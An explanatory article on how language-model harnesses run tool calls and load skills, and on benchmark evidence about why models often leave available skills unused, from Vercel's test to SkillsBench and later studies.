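# Why language models leave available skills and tools unused, and how training shapes when they call them

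## What happens when a model calls a tool or a skill?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses everything in its input so far, called its prompt or context, to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. This cycle alone cannot look up the weather or edit a file. When a coding assistant edits a file, the model writes text that an ordinary program recognises as a request, and that program makes the edit.

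A language model runs inside a program called a harness, which builds the model's prompt, checks the output for requests, runs them and returns the results. A tool call is model output in a set format that the harness executes as a function. Since late 2025, some harnesses have also offered skills, folders of written instructions that the model can load on request. Models often do a task without calling an available, relevant tool or skill, and they sometimes call tools they do not need. Both errors depend on which tokens the model writes at particular points in a session.

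### One call, step by step

Google documents the full tool-call format of its open model Gemma 4, including the individual markers. In Google's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the developer has supplied one function, `get_current_weather`.

The harness first writes a definition of the function into the prompt. The definition contains the function's name, a one-sentence description, and the names and types of its arguments, but not its code. These few lines are the only information the model has about the tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the manual for a widely used library that generates these definitions, advises developers that the names and descriptive text are what matter, because the library ignores the code inside the function.

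The model then generates. It writes a special marker that opens a call, followed by this text (minus the format's special quotation marks around the place name):

`call:get_current_weather{location:Tokyo, JP}`

The model then writes a closing marker, generation stops, and the harness takes over. In OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models, the model can end its output with one token for a finished answer or another for a tool call, and the serving software must stop generation at either.

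Next the harness parses the output. Google's sample code uses a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) to extract the function name and arguments, then runs the function. Text that doesn't match the pattern isn't treated as a call, so if the model only writes that it will check the weather, no function runs and the user just sees that sentence. Patterns differ between harnesses. Google's sample accepts only letters, digits and underscores in a function's name, while vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, also accepts hyphens and dots. The same model output calling a tool named `get-weather` would therefore run under vLLM but not under Google's sample code.

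Finally, the harness appends the result (15 degrees, sunny) to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model answers the user in an ordinary sentence. In longer jobs the loop repeats, and the model uses each result to decide what to do next. A trace is the full record of a session, including the prompt, the model's text, its calls and their results. Researchers count calls in traces, and developers can use traces to train models.

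### The call as a sampled probability

At the point where the Tokyo call began, the model could have begun a sentence instead. Which of the two happens depends on scores. At each position the model computes a score for every token, and a standard rule called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. When only two continuations are in serious contention, the rule reduces to

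P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where *d* is the score for starting a call minus the score for starting an answer in prose.

Suppose *d* is −2. Since *e*² is about 7.4, the probability is 1/8.4, so about 12% of runs of the same prompt will contain the call. If the developer adds an instruction to the prompt to use the weather tool for weather questions, and this raises the call's score by 3, the difference becomes +1 and the probability rises to about 73%. About 27% of runs still won't contain the call, with the same model and the same tool.

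These scores are invented, but the curve has the same shape for any scores. Adding the same 3 to *d* raises the probability of a call from 0.25% to just under 5% if *d* starts at −6, and from 88% to 99% if it starts at +2. An instruction can therefore look powerful on one tool and nearly useless on another, even though it shifts the score by the same amount on both. Many harnesses also set a "temperature", a number that divides the scores before the softmax. As it approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token every time, so the call that had a 12% probability never happens and the one that had 73% always does.

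In real sessions, a tool call involves more than a single choice between two tokens. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and each sentence of it changes the scores of the tokens that follow. In an example from Google, a user asks Gemma 4 whether it is a good time to go running in Seoul, without mentioning the weather. The model reasons that the answer depends on current conditions and that its one available function can supply them, then calls the function. Google says such reasoning makes function calling significantly more accurate, but supports this with an example and no figures.

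A long session also offers more than one opportunity for a call. Five opportunities at 12% each would produce at least one call in 47% of sessions if they were independent, but they are not, because whatever the model wrote at the first one stays in the prompt. The model then computes its next scores from text that may include an attempt half finished without the tool.

In coding work, the alternative to calling a particular tool is often calling a different one. A model may be almost certain to open a call, but then name the function that edits files when the one that fetches instructions would have been more useful. If it opens a call 95% of the time and names the useful tool in 10% of those calls, the useful tool runs 9.5% of the time, even though the session contains many calls.

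### Skills and project files

Skills are instructions that a model can fetch in this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced them in October 2025 in *Introducing Claude Skills* and a more technical post dated 16 October, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. On 18 December 2025, it published the format as an open standard so that one skill could work with different companies' products (*Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*).

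Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of that standard, a skill is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The body, with the actual procedure, comes after them, and the folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The contents reach the model in stages:

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt, at a cost of about 100 tokens per skill.
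2. The body enters the prompt only when the model activates the skill. The standard recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens.
3. Other files load when the task needs them.

Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF files. The prompt begins with the list of skills and the user's message. The model calls a general command-line tool to read the skill's `SKILL.md`, then reads a second file about filling in forms, and then does the task. Loading a skill is therefore itself a tool call, which the model generates with some probability, like any other. Listing fifty skills at startup takes about 5,000 tokens, whereas loading all fifty bodies would take up to 250,000 if each were the recommended maximum length.

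Staged loading makes the description very important. It has to tell the model what the skill does and when to call it, which is the skill's trigger condition. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists the operations (extracting text and tables, filling forms, merging files) and then the situations in which to use the skill, such as when a user mentions a form. The trigger condition is written in ordinary prose, and it affects the model's output only through the scores.

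The standard also leaves much to the harness. The programmer Simon Willison called it tiny and "quite heavily under-specified" the day after its release (Willison 2025, *Agent Skills*). His example was a loosely defined metadata field, but the standard also does not prescribe how a harness should word the introduction to its list of skills for the model. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes several choices made in Claude Code, the company's coding harness. Claude Code cuts off each skill's listing at 1,536 characters and does not list skills stored in a subfolder until the model reads or edits a file there. A user can also start a skill by typing its name, and the skill's author can allow only this method, which prevents the model from starting the skill.

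Unlike a skill, a project file doesn't depend on the model deciding to load it, because the harness normally puts the whole file into the prompt, whatever the task. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, a plain text file in which developers tell coding agents how to build and test a project and what style to follow. Its maintainers report that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. In December 2025, OpenAI contributed the format to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic says that CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file in Claude Code, is likewise loaded from the start, whereas a skill's body loads only when the skill is used. The model can still fail to follow a project file, since an instruction to run the tests takes effect only if the model writes the call that runs them.

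The two arrangements can be compared by their invocation rate, which is the share of trials in which the model calls the skill or tool in question. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 87 tasks with matching skills, counts a trial if its trace shows the model reading or invoking one of the skills supplied for that task. It excludes skills bundled with the harness. This count shows that the model opened the instructions, but not whether it followed them or whether they helped.

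A missed call is a trial in which a relevant skill or tool was available and the model did not call it, even if the model still solved the task. A needless call is one made when the model would have done as well or better without it. Identifying a needless call requires comparing runs with and without the call.

Anthropic calls these errors undertriggering and overtriggering. When it launched skills, it told users that Claude invokes relevant ones automatically. But its guide for skill authors, *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude*, sets a target of triggering on 90% of relevant requests and calls its targets aspirational. The guide suggests adding detail and keywords to the description when a skill fails to load, and adding explicit exclusions when it loads too often.

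### A common explanation

Why would a model pass over a skill whose description is sitting in its prompt? A common answer is that skills are simply too new. A user named motoboi put it compactly on 30 January 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in the thread *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (2026), which another user, maximedupre, had opened. The thread concerned a test by Vercel, a web-hosting company, in which the agent never called the available skill in 56% of cases. The comment makes four claims:

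1. Models are text generators, and they learn to write the text that triggers a skill through reinforcement learning, from human examples and usage traces.
2. Skills are a new thing, so the training data holds too few samples of models using them.
3. Training cannot enforce their use, because skills rely on human language, which is ambiguous. Forcing a model to use skills always would make it "dumber".
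4. People's current sessions are producing the traces that will teach future models when to use a skill. "Just give it time."

This statement of the view comes from one pseudonymous person and includes no data. The first claim also conflates supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example traces, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own scored attempts. Some of the four claims could be true even if others are false. Ambiguous descriptions could be a lasting obstacle even if the shortage of examples were temporary, and new traces can fix the problem only to the extent that a shortage of examples caused it.

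Other users disputed parts of this account. The comment had contrasted skills with AGENTS.md, which it described as the kind of context models have always learned to follow. A user named vidarh replied that a skill's description also ends up in the context, so the difference is in how the harness composes the prompt. OJFord answered that Vercel had put an index of the documentation directly in AGENTS.md, so the model didn't have to request anything, whereas a skill requires the model to generate a call, and training can affect whether it does.

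In response, vidarh objected that a harness doesn't have to leave the choice to the main model. It could match the user's words against a list, compare numerical representations of their meaning, or ask a smaller model which descriptions fit. If that is right, the third claim holds at most for harnesses that leave the decision to the model. A developer who needs a skill in every session can have the harness load it every time, but this takes up context space and, as vidarh conceded, gives up the main benefit of having skills.

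## How often do models leave a useful skill unused?

The 56% figure behind the Hacker News argument comes from a small test of one skill. In other tests from 2026, the rate of missed calls ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the harness and the task. A missed call doesn't always hurt performance, because models solve some tasks without the skill. Models also fail many tasks after loading the skill, and researchers disagree about whether these failures or missed calls are the bigger problem.

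### A test of one documentation skill

In a January 2026 test by Vercel, a coding agent did not call an available skill in 56% of cases. The skill contained documentation for functions added in version 16 of Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. These functions were missing from the models' training data, so coding agents wrote incorrect code or fell back on older methods. Vercel was testing whether the skill would improve the agent's code.

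The test compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Overall pass rate | Build | Lint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill installed | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill installed, with an instruction to call it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last three columns give the share of tasks in which the code compiled, passed automated style checks and behaved correctly.

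The instruction, a sentence in AGENTS.md, told the agent to explore the project first and then invoke the skill. It raised the invocation rate above 95%. A blunter version, which said the agent "MUST" invoke the skill, gave worse results because the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project itself. In one task, it wrote the correct page but missed a required change to the project's configuration file.

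The index was an 8-kilobyte list of documentation files, with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the agent had learned in training. The agent still had to open the files it needed, so Vercel isn't quite right to attribute the perfect score partly to the agent not having to decide whether to look something up. The index gave the agent both new information and a new instruction, and the test didn't measure their effects separately.

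Vercel does not name the model or give the number of tasks in its post. Every rate in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 19 (53% is 10 of 19, and 79% is 15 of 19), so the suite may have had only 19 tasks. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the score for correct behaviour fell from 63% to 58% once the skill was installed, but in a suite of 19 that would be a difference of one task.

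The agent called the skill in 44% of cases, yet the overall pass rate didn't change. With the instruction, it called the skill in about 95% of cases and the pass rate rose 26 points. If the gain were proportional to the call rate, calling the skill in 44% of cases would have added about 12 points. That is only about two extra passes in a suite of 19 tasks, and chance could easily hide them. The agent may also have called the skill mostly on tasks it could already do, or the advice to explore the project first may have helped by itself.

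Another possibility is that the 56% and the pass rates come from different tasks. The post gives the 56% before explaining that Vercel rewrote its first suite, which had ambiguous prompts and tested functions that models already knew. Also, no whole number of tasks out of 19 rounds to 56%.

Vercel has a commercial interest in agents that write good Next.js code, and the post promotes a command that installs the index. But the company had expected the skill to outperform the index.

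### Do longer sessions help?

In Codeminer42's *Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong*, a software developer objects that Vercel's tests consisted of a single prompt, so the model had to decide whether to load a skill without any earlier conversation. In ordinary work, the user and the model exchange several messages, and the added context may make a skill's relevance clearer.

The developer tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, using five scripted sessions with 17 user messages in total. In one session, the user asks for a function that validates email addresses, then support for international addresses, then a bug fix, and finally a cleaner structure. The skills covered general working methods, such as writing tests before code and debugging systematically.

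With only the skills installed, the model called one after 1 of the 17 messages. With a line in CLAUDE.md telling it to invoke the relevant skill before coding, it called one after 5 of them. The highest count, 10, came with Superpowers, a plugin that adds a much more forceful version of the same instruction at the start of every session. Codeminer42 reports these counts as shares of 15, although its tables list 17 messages for each setup.

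Counting by message can understate skill use, because a skill's text stays in the prompt after the model loads it, so the model has little reason to load it again. The model called a skill at least once in 1 of 5 sessions with the plain skills, 4 of 5 with the line in CLAUDE.md, and 5 of 5 with Superpowers.

In the same developer's single-prompt tests, the model never called the plain skills, and with Superpowers it called skills about 10% of the time. Longer sessions therefore greatly increased skill use when the prompt already pushed the model towards skills, but hardly changed it otherwise. Five sessions are too few to estimate rates reliably, but they offer little support for the idea that single prompts explain Vercel's result.

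### The same model under different conditions

SkillsBench provides much larger counts. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on its 87 tasks, running each task three times with the matching skills installed and three times without. The tasks are specialist jobs, such as finding flood risks in river data or comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings, and a program checks each result. The task instructions never name a skill, so the model has to pick the right one itself.

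In total, the models called one of the supplied skills in 3,410 of 4,695 trials, or 73%. The rate ranged from 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands, an open-source harness, to 99.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

The harness strongly affected how often some models called skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro called them in 90.4% of trials in Google's Gemini CLI but only 54.0% in OpenHands, where GPT-5.5 still reached 92.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 called skills more often in OpenHands (74.3%) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (68.2%), yet it solved more tasks in Claude Code (61.2% against 53.1%).

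Even a model that nearly always calls skills may ignore some that the harness presents differently. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues had models write their own skills before attempting each task. They inspected 12 traces from GPT-5.5 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, and 10 never mentioned the self-written skills. The same pairings had called the supplied skills, which the harnesses list through their normal discovery mechanism, in more than 90% of trials. The researchers chose the traces for their extreme results, so 10 of 12 is not an estimate of the overall rate.

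Rates of skill use can also fall sharply when every skill is properly installed. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, collected 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They installed all 83 and tested seven combinations of model and harness on 40 real audits containing 120 known vulnerabilities. The prompt didn't tell the models to use the skills.

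GPT-5.5 in Codex loaded skills in all 40 of its audits. It opened 27 different skills, often several in one audit, loading each when it reached code that the skill covered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the same harness with the same skills, never loaded one. Across all seven combinations, models loaded a skill in 57 of 280 audits, or 20%.

Five models appear in both studies:

| Model | SkillsBench trials with a call | Audits with a call |
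|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% (OpenHands), 99.2% (Codex) | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.9% | 0 of 40 |
| GLM 5.1 | 76.2% | 3 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.3% | 1 of 120, over three harnesses |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.9% | 13 of 40 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that whether a model loads skills depends mainly on its capability, and that the harness has limited impact. Their comparison within Codex shows that the model matters, but Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't fit their conclusion well. Without skills, it found more vulnerabilities than any other model except GPT-5.5, yet it loaded no skills, while the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash loaded them in a third of its audits.

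DeepSeek V4 Pro can call skills, because it did so in most of its SkillsBench trials. The two studies differ in their tasks, the number of skills available and, in most rows of the table, the harness. Any of these differences could have caused the drop. An invocation rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a rate from one benchmark may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

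### What a missed call costs

A missed call does harm only if the skill would have changed the outcome. On the flood-risk task in SkillsBench, for example, models without the skill improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. Models with the skill, which specified the standard method and the exact functions to call, passed 68.5% of the time. Skills raised pass rates by an average of 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, where Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more from training.

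Their counts also allow a rough estimate for a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands solved about 138 of its 261 trials with skills installed (52.8%). It called a skill in 141 of those trials and solved about 97 of them (68.7%). That leaves about 41 solved out of the other 120, or 34%, which is close to the 33.8% it solved with no skills installed. On the face of it, calling a skill doubled the success rate, and having skills installed made almost no difference when the model didn't call one.

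These figures are suggestive, but they can't establish what the skills did, because the trials with a call were not a random sample. The model may have called skills mainly on tasks that it was likely to solve in any case. The 33.8% also covers all 87 tasks, while the 120 trials without a call could be an easier or harder selection. The same calculation for other combinations shows how much this can matter:

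| Model and harness | Trials with a call | Solved, with a call | Solved, without a call | Solved, no skills installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 68.2% | 63.9% | 55% | 43.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenHands | 57.9% | 57.3% | 49% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 54.0% | 68.7% | 34% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 46.4% | 29.8% | 12% | 16.0% |

Kimi K2.6 solved 49% of the trials in which it didn't open the installed skills, but only 33.4% when none were installed. Unopened skills are unlikely to have helped, so Kimi probably skipped them on the easier tasks, where it needed them less. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite shows the opposite pattern, and may have skipped them on tasks too hard for it.

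Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, measured how badly this kind of comparison can mislead. They gave 17 models a tool for searching a small library of skills, and ran each task once with the tool and once without it. They then looked only at the tasks in which the model had retrieved a skill. If there are *n* such tasks, and *b* of them went from failure to success with the tool while *c* went from success to failure, the effect of retrieval is

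(*b* − *c*) / *n*

On a sample of 80 short programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 did 31.6 points better on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than on those where it didn't. But on the tasks where it retrieved one, it did 9.1 points worse with the tool than without it. The 31.6-point gap mostly reflected which tasks the model retrieved skills for, and any comparison between trials with and without a call has the same selection problem. The negative effect may not apply to SkillsBench, because many of the 17 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026 and the library held only nine programming skills.

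A better way to find the cost is to make the model load the skills, and then compare its results with what it achieves when left to choose. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, did this in April with 84 of the SkillsBench tasks, running each one three times per condition. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the results were:

| Condition | Solved | Loaded any skill | Loaded all the matching skills |
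|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4% | – | – |
| Matching skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | – | – |
| Matching skills, free choice | 51.2% | 62% | 49% |
| Matching skills among distractors, free choice | 43.5% | – | 31% |

The distractors were other skills that a search returned for the same task, added to bring the list to five. The matching skills were still on the list, and the model had only five descriptions to read.

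Loading the matching skills raised Claude's score by 20 points. The gain fell to about 16 points when Claude could choose whether to load them, and to about 8 when the distractors were also present. Missed calls probably account for much of the loss, but a distractor can also lower the score if the model loads and follows it.

Of the other two models in the study, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B solved 41.2% of tasks when Liu and colleagues told it to load the skills and 31.6% when it could choose, so it lost almost half the skills' benefit. Kimi K2.5 did no worse when it could choose, solving 38.9% compared with 38.5% when told to load them. It loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs even without being told to.

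In the smart-contract audits, the only combination that loaded skills consistently also improved by far the most. GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 vulnerabilities without skills and 97 with them. Two repeats gave similar gains, from 79 to 95 and from 78 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 62 to 64 without opening a skill, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex went from 34 to 32. Changes of two or three are therefore within the ordinary variation between runs, and GPT-5.5's gains are far larger.

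Gao and colleagues infer that the other models gained little mainly because they didn't use the skills. That is plausible for Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers never forced a model to load a skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have found no more vulnerabilities even if it had read the same instructions.

### Skills that load without helping

A model can load the right skill and then ignore it, misapply it, or follow it faithfully and still fail.

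A model can load skills more often and still solve fewer tasks. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had each model search a large skill collection and then rewrite the skills it found to suit the task. For Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that loaded a skill rose from 70% to 95%, while the share of tasks solved fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes misjudged which skills were useful and so wrote misleading versions. Claude Opus 4.6 gained from the rewriting when the collection included the matching skills. Without those skills in the collection, its loading rate rose from 16% to 61%, but its success rate stayed at about 38%.

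Irrelevant skills may also lower performance, particularly for weaker models. The researchers removed the matching skills from the collection and let each model search the remaining 34,000 or so general-purpose ones. Kimi solved 19.8% of tasks, compared with 21.8% with no skills, and Qwen solved 19.7%, compared with 20.5%. Claude stayed three points above its no-skill baseline. It also loaded a skill in only 16% of runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen.

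Those two drops are weak evidence of harm, since they amount to about five of 252 runs for Kimi and two for Qwen (84 tasks, three runs each). Cho and Park found larger effects in their paired runs. In each of three samples from the same programming benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite did between 15.6 and 22.2 points worse on tasks where it had retrieved a skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between zero and 2.7 points on those samples. The tasks were short exercises that many models can do without help, so a general procedure had little to add and could easily interfere.

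Skills written for a particular kind of task can also lower pass rates, as they did on average for 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. When Li and colleagues compared the traces, they found skills that prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would have taken by default, or sent the model to software it couldn't debug. The largest drops were only 7.4 points, or about 4 of the 54 trials for each of those tasks. Such calls are needless, even though the skill's description matched the task.

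The quality of the instructions also matters. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated skills from records of an agent's earlier attempts. On a set of SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex had a success rate of 50.8% without these skills. Skills built from five successful attempts raised the rate to 72.5%, and skills built from five failed attempts lowered it to 45.0%.

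The same researchers classified 240 traces by hand to see how skills affected the models' work. In 65.7% of the cases with a skill, it mainly gave the model a reliable order of steps and checks. In 4.5%, it mainly supplied missing facts. This may explain their finding that models could succeed without calling the exact skill intended for a task, and could fail despite calling it. A related skill can suggest a good order of work, while the correct one may not help with a time limit or missing software. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the precision of the models' skill use, measured against the intended skill, fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success remained stable.

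A trial can thus count as a missed call for the intended skill even though the model found adequate guidance elsewhere.

### Is loading the main bottleneck?

Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues name two bottlenecks, selection and the quality of the skills that a search returns, and Gao and colleagues call triggering a primary bottleneck. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions about different conditions.

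Li and colleagues counted about 2,330 failed SkillsBench trials in which skills were installed. The model had called a skill in roughly 1,520 of them, or 65%, so most of these failures need some remedy other than more calls. GPT-5.5 in Codex is the clearest example, since it called a skill in 259 of 261 trials and still failed a third of them.

That leaves about 800 failures in trials without a call. Models solved 55% of the trials with a call and about 38% of those without. If loading a skill in every trial had raised the 38% to 55%, the overall pass rate would have risen by about five points. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for Gemini, because the two groups contain different tasks. But the result is close to the 4.2 points that Claude Opus 4.6 gained from forced loading on nearly the same set of tasks. Five points is a modest share of the failures, but a larger share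 of the 16.6 points that skills added to the average pass rate.

SkillsBench also makes selection fairly easy, because three-quarters of its tasks come with three skills or fewer, and contributors matched them to the task. Adding a few distractors increased the drop in Claude's score from about 4 points to about 12. The audits offered 83 overlapping skills, and three of the seven combinations never loaded one, so the contents couldn't help them. For a developer whose agent resembles those three, triggering is the first thing to fix.

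Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that the skills in SkillsBench nearly spell out the answer. For one task about flooding, the three skills supply the data service to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Failing to load skills this specific hurts performance unusually badly. When only general-purpose skills were available, Claude loaded a skill in 16% of runs and finished three points above its baseline, while Qwen loaded one in 55% and finished slightly below its own. Leaving most of those skills unopened may have been the better policy, and a developer who saw only the two invocation rates would have wrongly ranked Qwen above Claude.

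## Why does a model skip a skill it can see?

A model has to decide whether to load a skill before it has read the procedure inside. It may therefore skip a skill because the description is poor, or because of other text in the prompt, such as a similar skill's description or an instruction to work without help. Even when the prompt is clear, the model may misjudge whether it needs help, or correctly judge that it does and still not call the skill.

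### Judging a skill by its description

In *Skill Creator*, a skill for writing other skills, Anthropic writes that Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills, meaning it doesn't use them when they would help. To counter this, Anthropic recommends making skill descriptions a little "pushy". Its example starts with a plain description of how to build a dashboard of internal company data, then adds an instruction to use the skill whenever the user mentions dashboards, data visualisation or internal metrics, even if the user never asks for a dashboard.

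Anthropic gives no rate for this tendency. The text dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, so it may not describe later models. It fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that Opus 4.6 loaded a skill in only 62% of runs when it could choose freely among skills matched to the task.

A description that urges the model more strongly to use a skill raises the score for calling it on every request that resembles the description's wording, including requests that don't need the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger wording adds 2 to the difference between the score for calling the skill and the score for carrying on without it. A relevant request that led to a call 50% of the time now does so 88% of the time, while an irrelevant one goes from 1.8% to 12%. If a user makes ten irrelevant requests for every relevant one, the new wording prevents about 0.4 missed calls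 and adds about one needless call for each relevant request. Whoever writes a description therefore has to test it on both kinds of request.

Anthropic's explanation for missed calls is that Claude consults skills only for tasks it can't easily handle on its own, so a one-step request to read a PDF may not trigger a skill even if the description matches perfectly. Anthropic says complex or specialised requests "reliably trigger skills when the description matches", but "reliably" is too strong for at least some Claude models. Opus 4.7 called a skill in 68.2% of its SkillsBench trials in Claude Code, and Opus 4.8 loaded none in 40 smart-contract audits, which are highly specialised.

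If Anthropic is right about simple tasks, models may skip one common type of skill, the type that records a team's preferences. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a post about tools for testing skills, distinguishes these from skills that help Claude do something it can't do consistently. One example of a preference skill is reviewing a confidentiality agreement against set criteria. Claude can review such an agreement without a skill, so the task looks easy, and a model that loads skills only when a task seems hard would skip this one, even though it can't guess which criteria the team uses.

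The tools in that post include an automatic procedure for improving descriptions. Claude writes 20 test requests, about half of which should trigger the skill. The rest share the skill's vocabulary but need something else. The program uses 12 requests to revise the description and holds back 8 to test it. It runs each request three times, has Claude propose a better description based on the failures, and repeats this up to five times. It keeps the version with the highest score on the held-back requests.

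Anthropic ran the procedure on its own document-creation skills and reports better triggering on 5 of 6. It doesn't give the rates before or after, so the gains could be large or tiny. The program also picks the best of several scores, each based on only eight requests, so one lucky result adds 12.5 percentage points and can decide the winner. If Anthropic measured the improvement on those same eight requests, 5 of 6 is weak evidence.

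Small tests are a problem for ordinary skill authors too. Anthropic suggests running 10 to 20 relevant requests to check whether a skill meets the target of triggering on 90% of them. A skill that really triggers 75% of the time would trigger on at least 9 requests in about a quarter of 10-request tests.

Some skills come with almost no information about when to use them. *SkillReducer*, a study by Yudong Gao and others, found that 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description for selecting them (cited in *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues' 2026 plan for a large experiment on skill use). Gao's group also tried to shorten the descriptions of 600 skills without changing when a model picked them. They set aside 64 because even the original description had failed to trigger the skill. Of the other 536, 252 still worked when shortened, while 284 needed some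 or all of the removed text restored.

More than half of the shortened descriptions therefore seem to have lost something important. But Lee and colleagues point out that Gao's group did not report repeated trials under identical conditions. A skill that triggers 70% of the time can pass with its original description and fail with a shorter one by chance, so the figure of 284 probably overstates the effect of the wording.

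Even a well-written description leaves out most of a skill. In *SkillRouter*, another study that Lee and colleagues cite, Zheng and others tested search programs that pick skills from a collection of 80,000. The programs' accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points when they could see only the skills' names and descriptions, not their bodies. The bodies of these skills therefore held a lot of information useful for choosing between them, and a model under staged loading has to choose without that information. The result doesn't measure how many calls a coding agent misses, because these programs select candidates before the model gets involved, and telling apart 80,000 skills is far harder than choosing among five.

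### Competing skills and contrary instructions

Adding skills can lower the chance that the model loads the right one. When Liu and colleagues added distractor skills, the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 loaded all the matching skills fell from 49% to 31%. The distractors made the list longer, but they also resembled the matching skills because they came from a search for the same task, so either could explain the drop. A developer should uninstall unused skills if length is the problem, or merge or rename overlapping ones if resemblance is.

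Lee and colleagues designed *Skill Roulette* to separate such causes. It is a registered report, which fixes the comparisons before the researchers collect any data, so it contains no results. They plan to run 20,400 trials in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, and the open-source OpenCode and Pi. Each harness will run both Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

The tasks concern a small web server that the researchers took from an earlier study protocol, and a standard trial asks for one change or check. In one task, the server throws away everything after the first line of a request, and the agent must make it read the headers. The standard list holds four skills, one of which matches the task. The experiment then changes one part of the setup at a time:

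| What changes | Conditions | Planned trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | Four tasks, each with a clearly matching skill | 2,160 |
| Detail in the name and description | Four levels of each, in all 16 combinations | 5,120 |
| Near-duplicate skills | Four entries for the same skill, worded differently | 960 |
| Conflict within a skill | The name fits one task and the description another | 960 |
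| Number of skills | 1, 6, 14 or 140 | 1,280 |
| Contrary instructions | Three kinds, each in five places | 4,800 |
| Pressure to use skills | Four strengths, with the matching skill present or absent | 2,560 |
| Wording of the task | Five edits, such as adding urgency | 1,920 |
| Several tasks at once | All four tasks in one prompt | 320 |
| Side effects | Whether a skill's presence prompts an action nobody requested | 320 |

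The conditions that vary detail are directly relevant to Anthropic's advice. The matching skill's name ranges from a meaningless label to "Request header reading", and its description ranges from the word "None" to a full version that covers the subject, the operation and when to use the skill. Comparing the two most detailed descriptions will show whether stating when to use the skill adds anything once the model can already tell what it does.

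One contrary instruction reads "Do not use skills or tools for this if you can do it yourself." Another states a project convention that conflicts with the task but doesn't mention skills. The researchers will place each in a code comment, a project document, the project instruction file, the user's request or the system prompt (the harness's own instructions to the model). A developer may have written such a line months before installing a skill, so it matters whether a stray comment can suppress a call as effectively as a direct request.

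The pressure conditions range from no instruction, to "Use skills where relevant", to an order to use a named skill. Lee and colleagues will repeat each condition with the matching skill removed, so that any call is to an irrelevant skill. This should show whether an instruction improves the model's choices or just makes it load more skills, relevant or not.

Before any of this, the matching skills have to pass a test in Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. The model must call each one in 60 trials out of 60. The number comes from a standard calculation. If the true invocation rate were 95%, the probability of *n* calls in a row would be 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at

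*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

A skill with no misses in 60 trials probably has a success rate above 95%. If a skill fails, the researchers may reword it or the task and try again, then collect 60 new baseline trials once all four skills have passed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the retries will favour wording that suits this model in this harness.

The test should also help evaluate Anthropic's explanation that Claude skips skills on tasks it can do alone. Reading request headers is easy for a current coding model, so if the explanation is right, Claude should fail to call the skill in some of the first attempts. If Claude calls it all sixty times, that would suggest that a close match between the task and the skill's description can outweigh the ease of the task.

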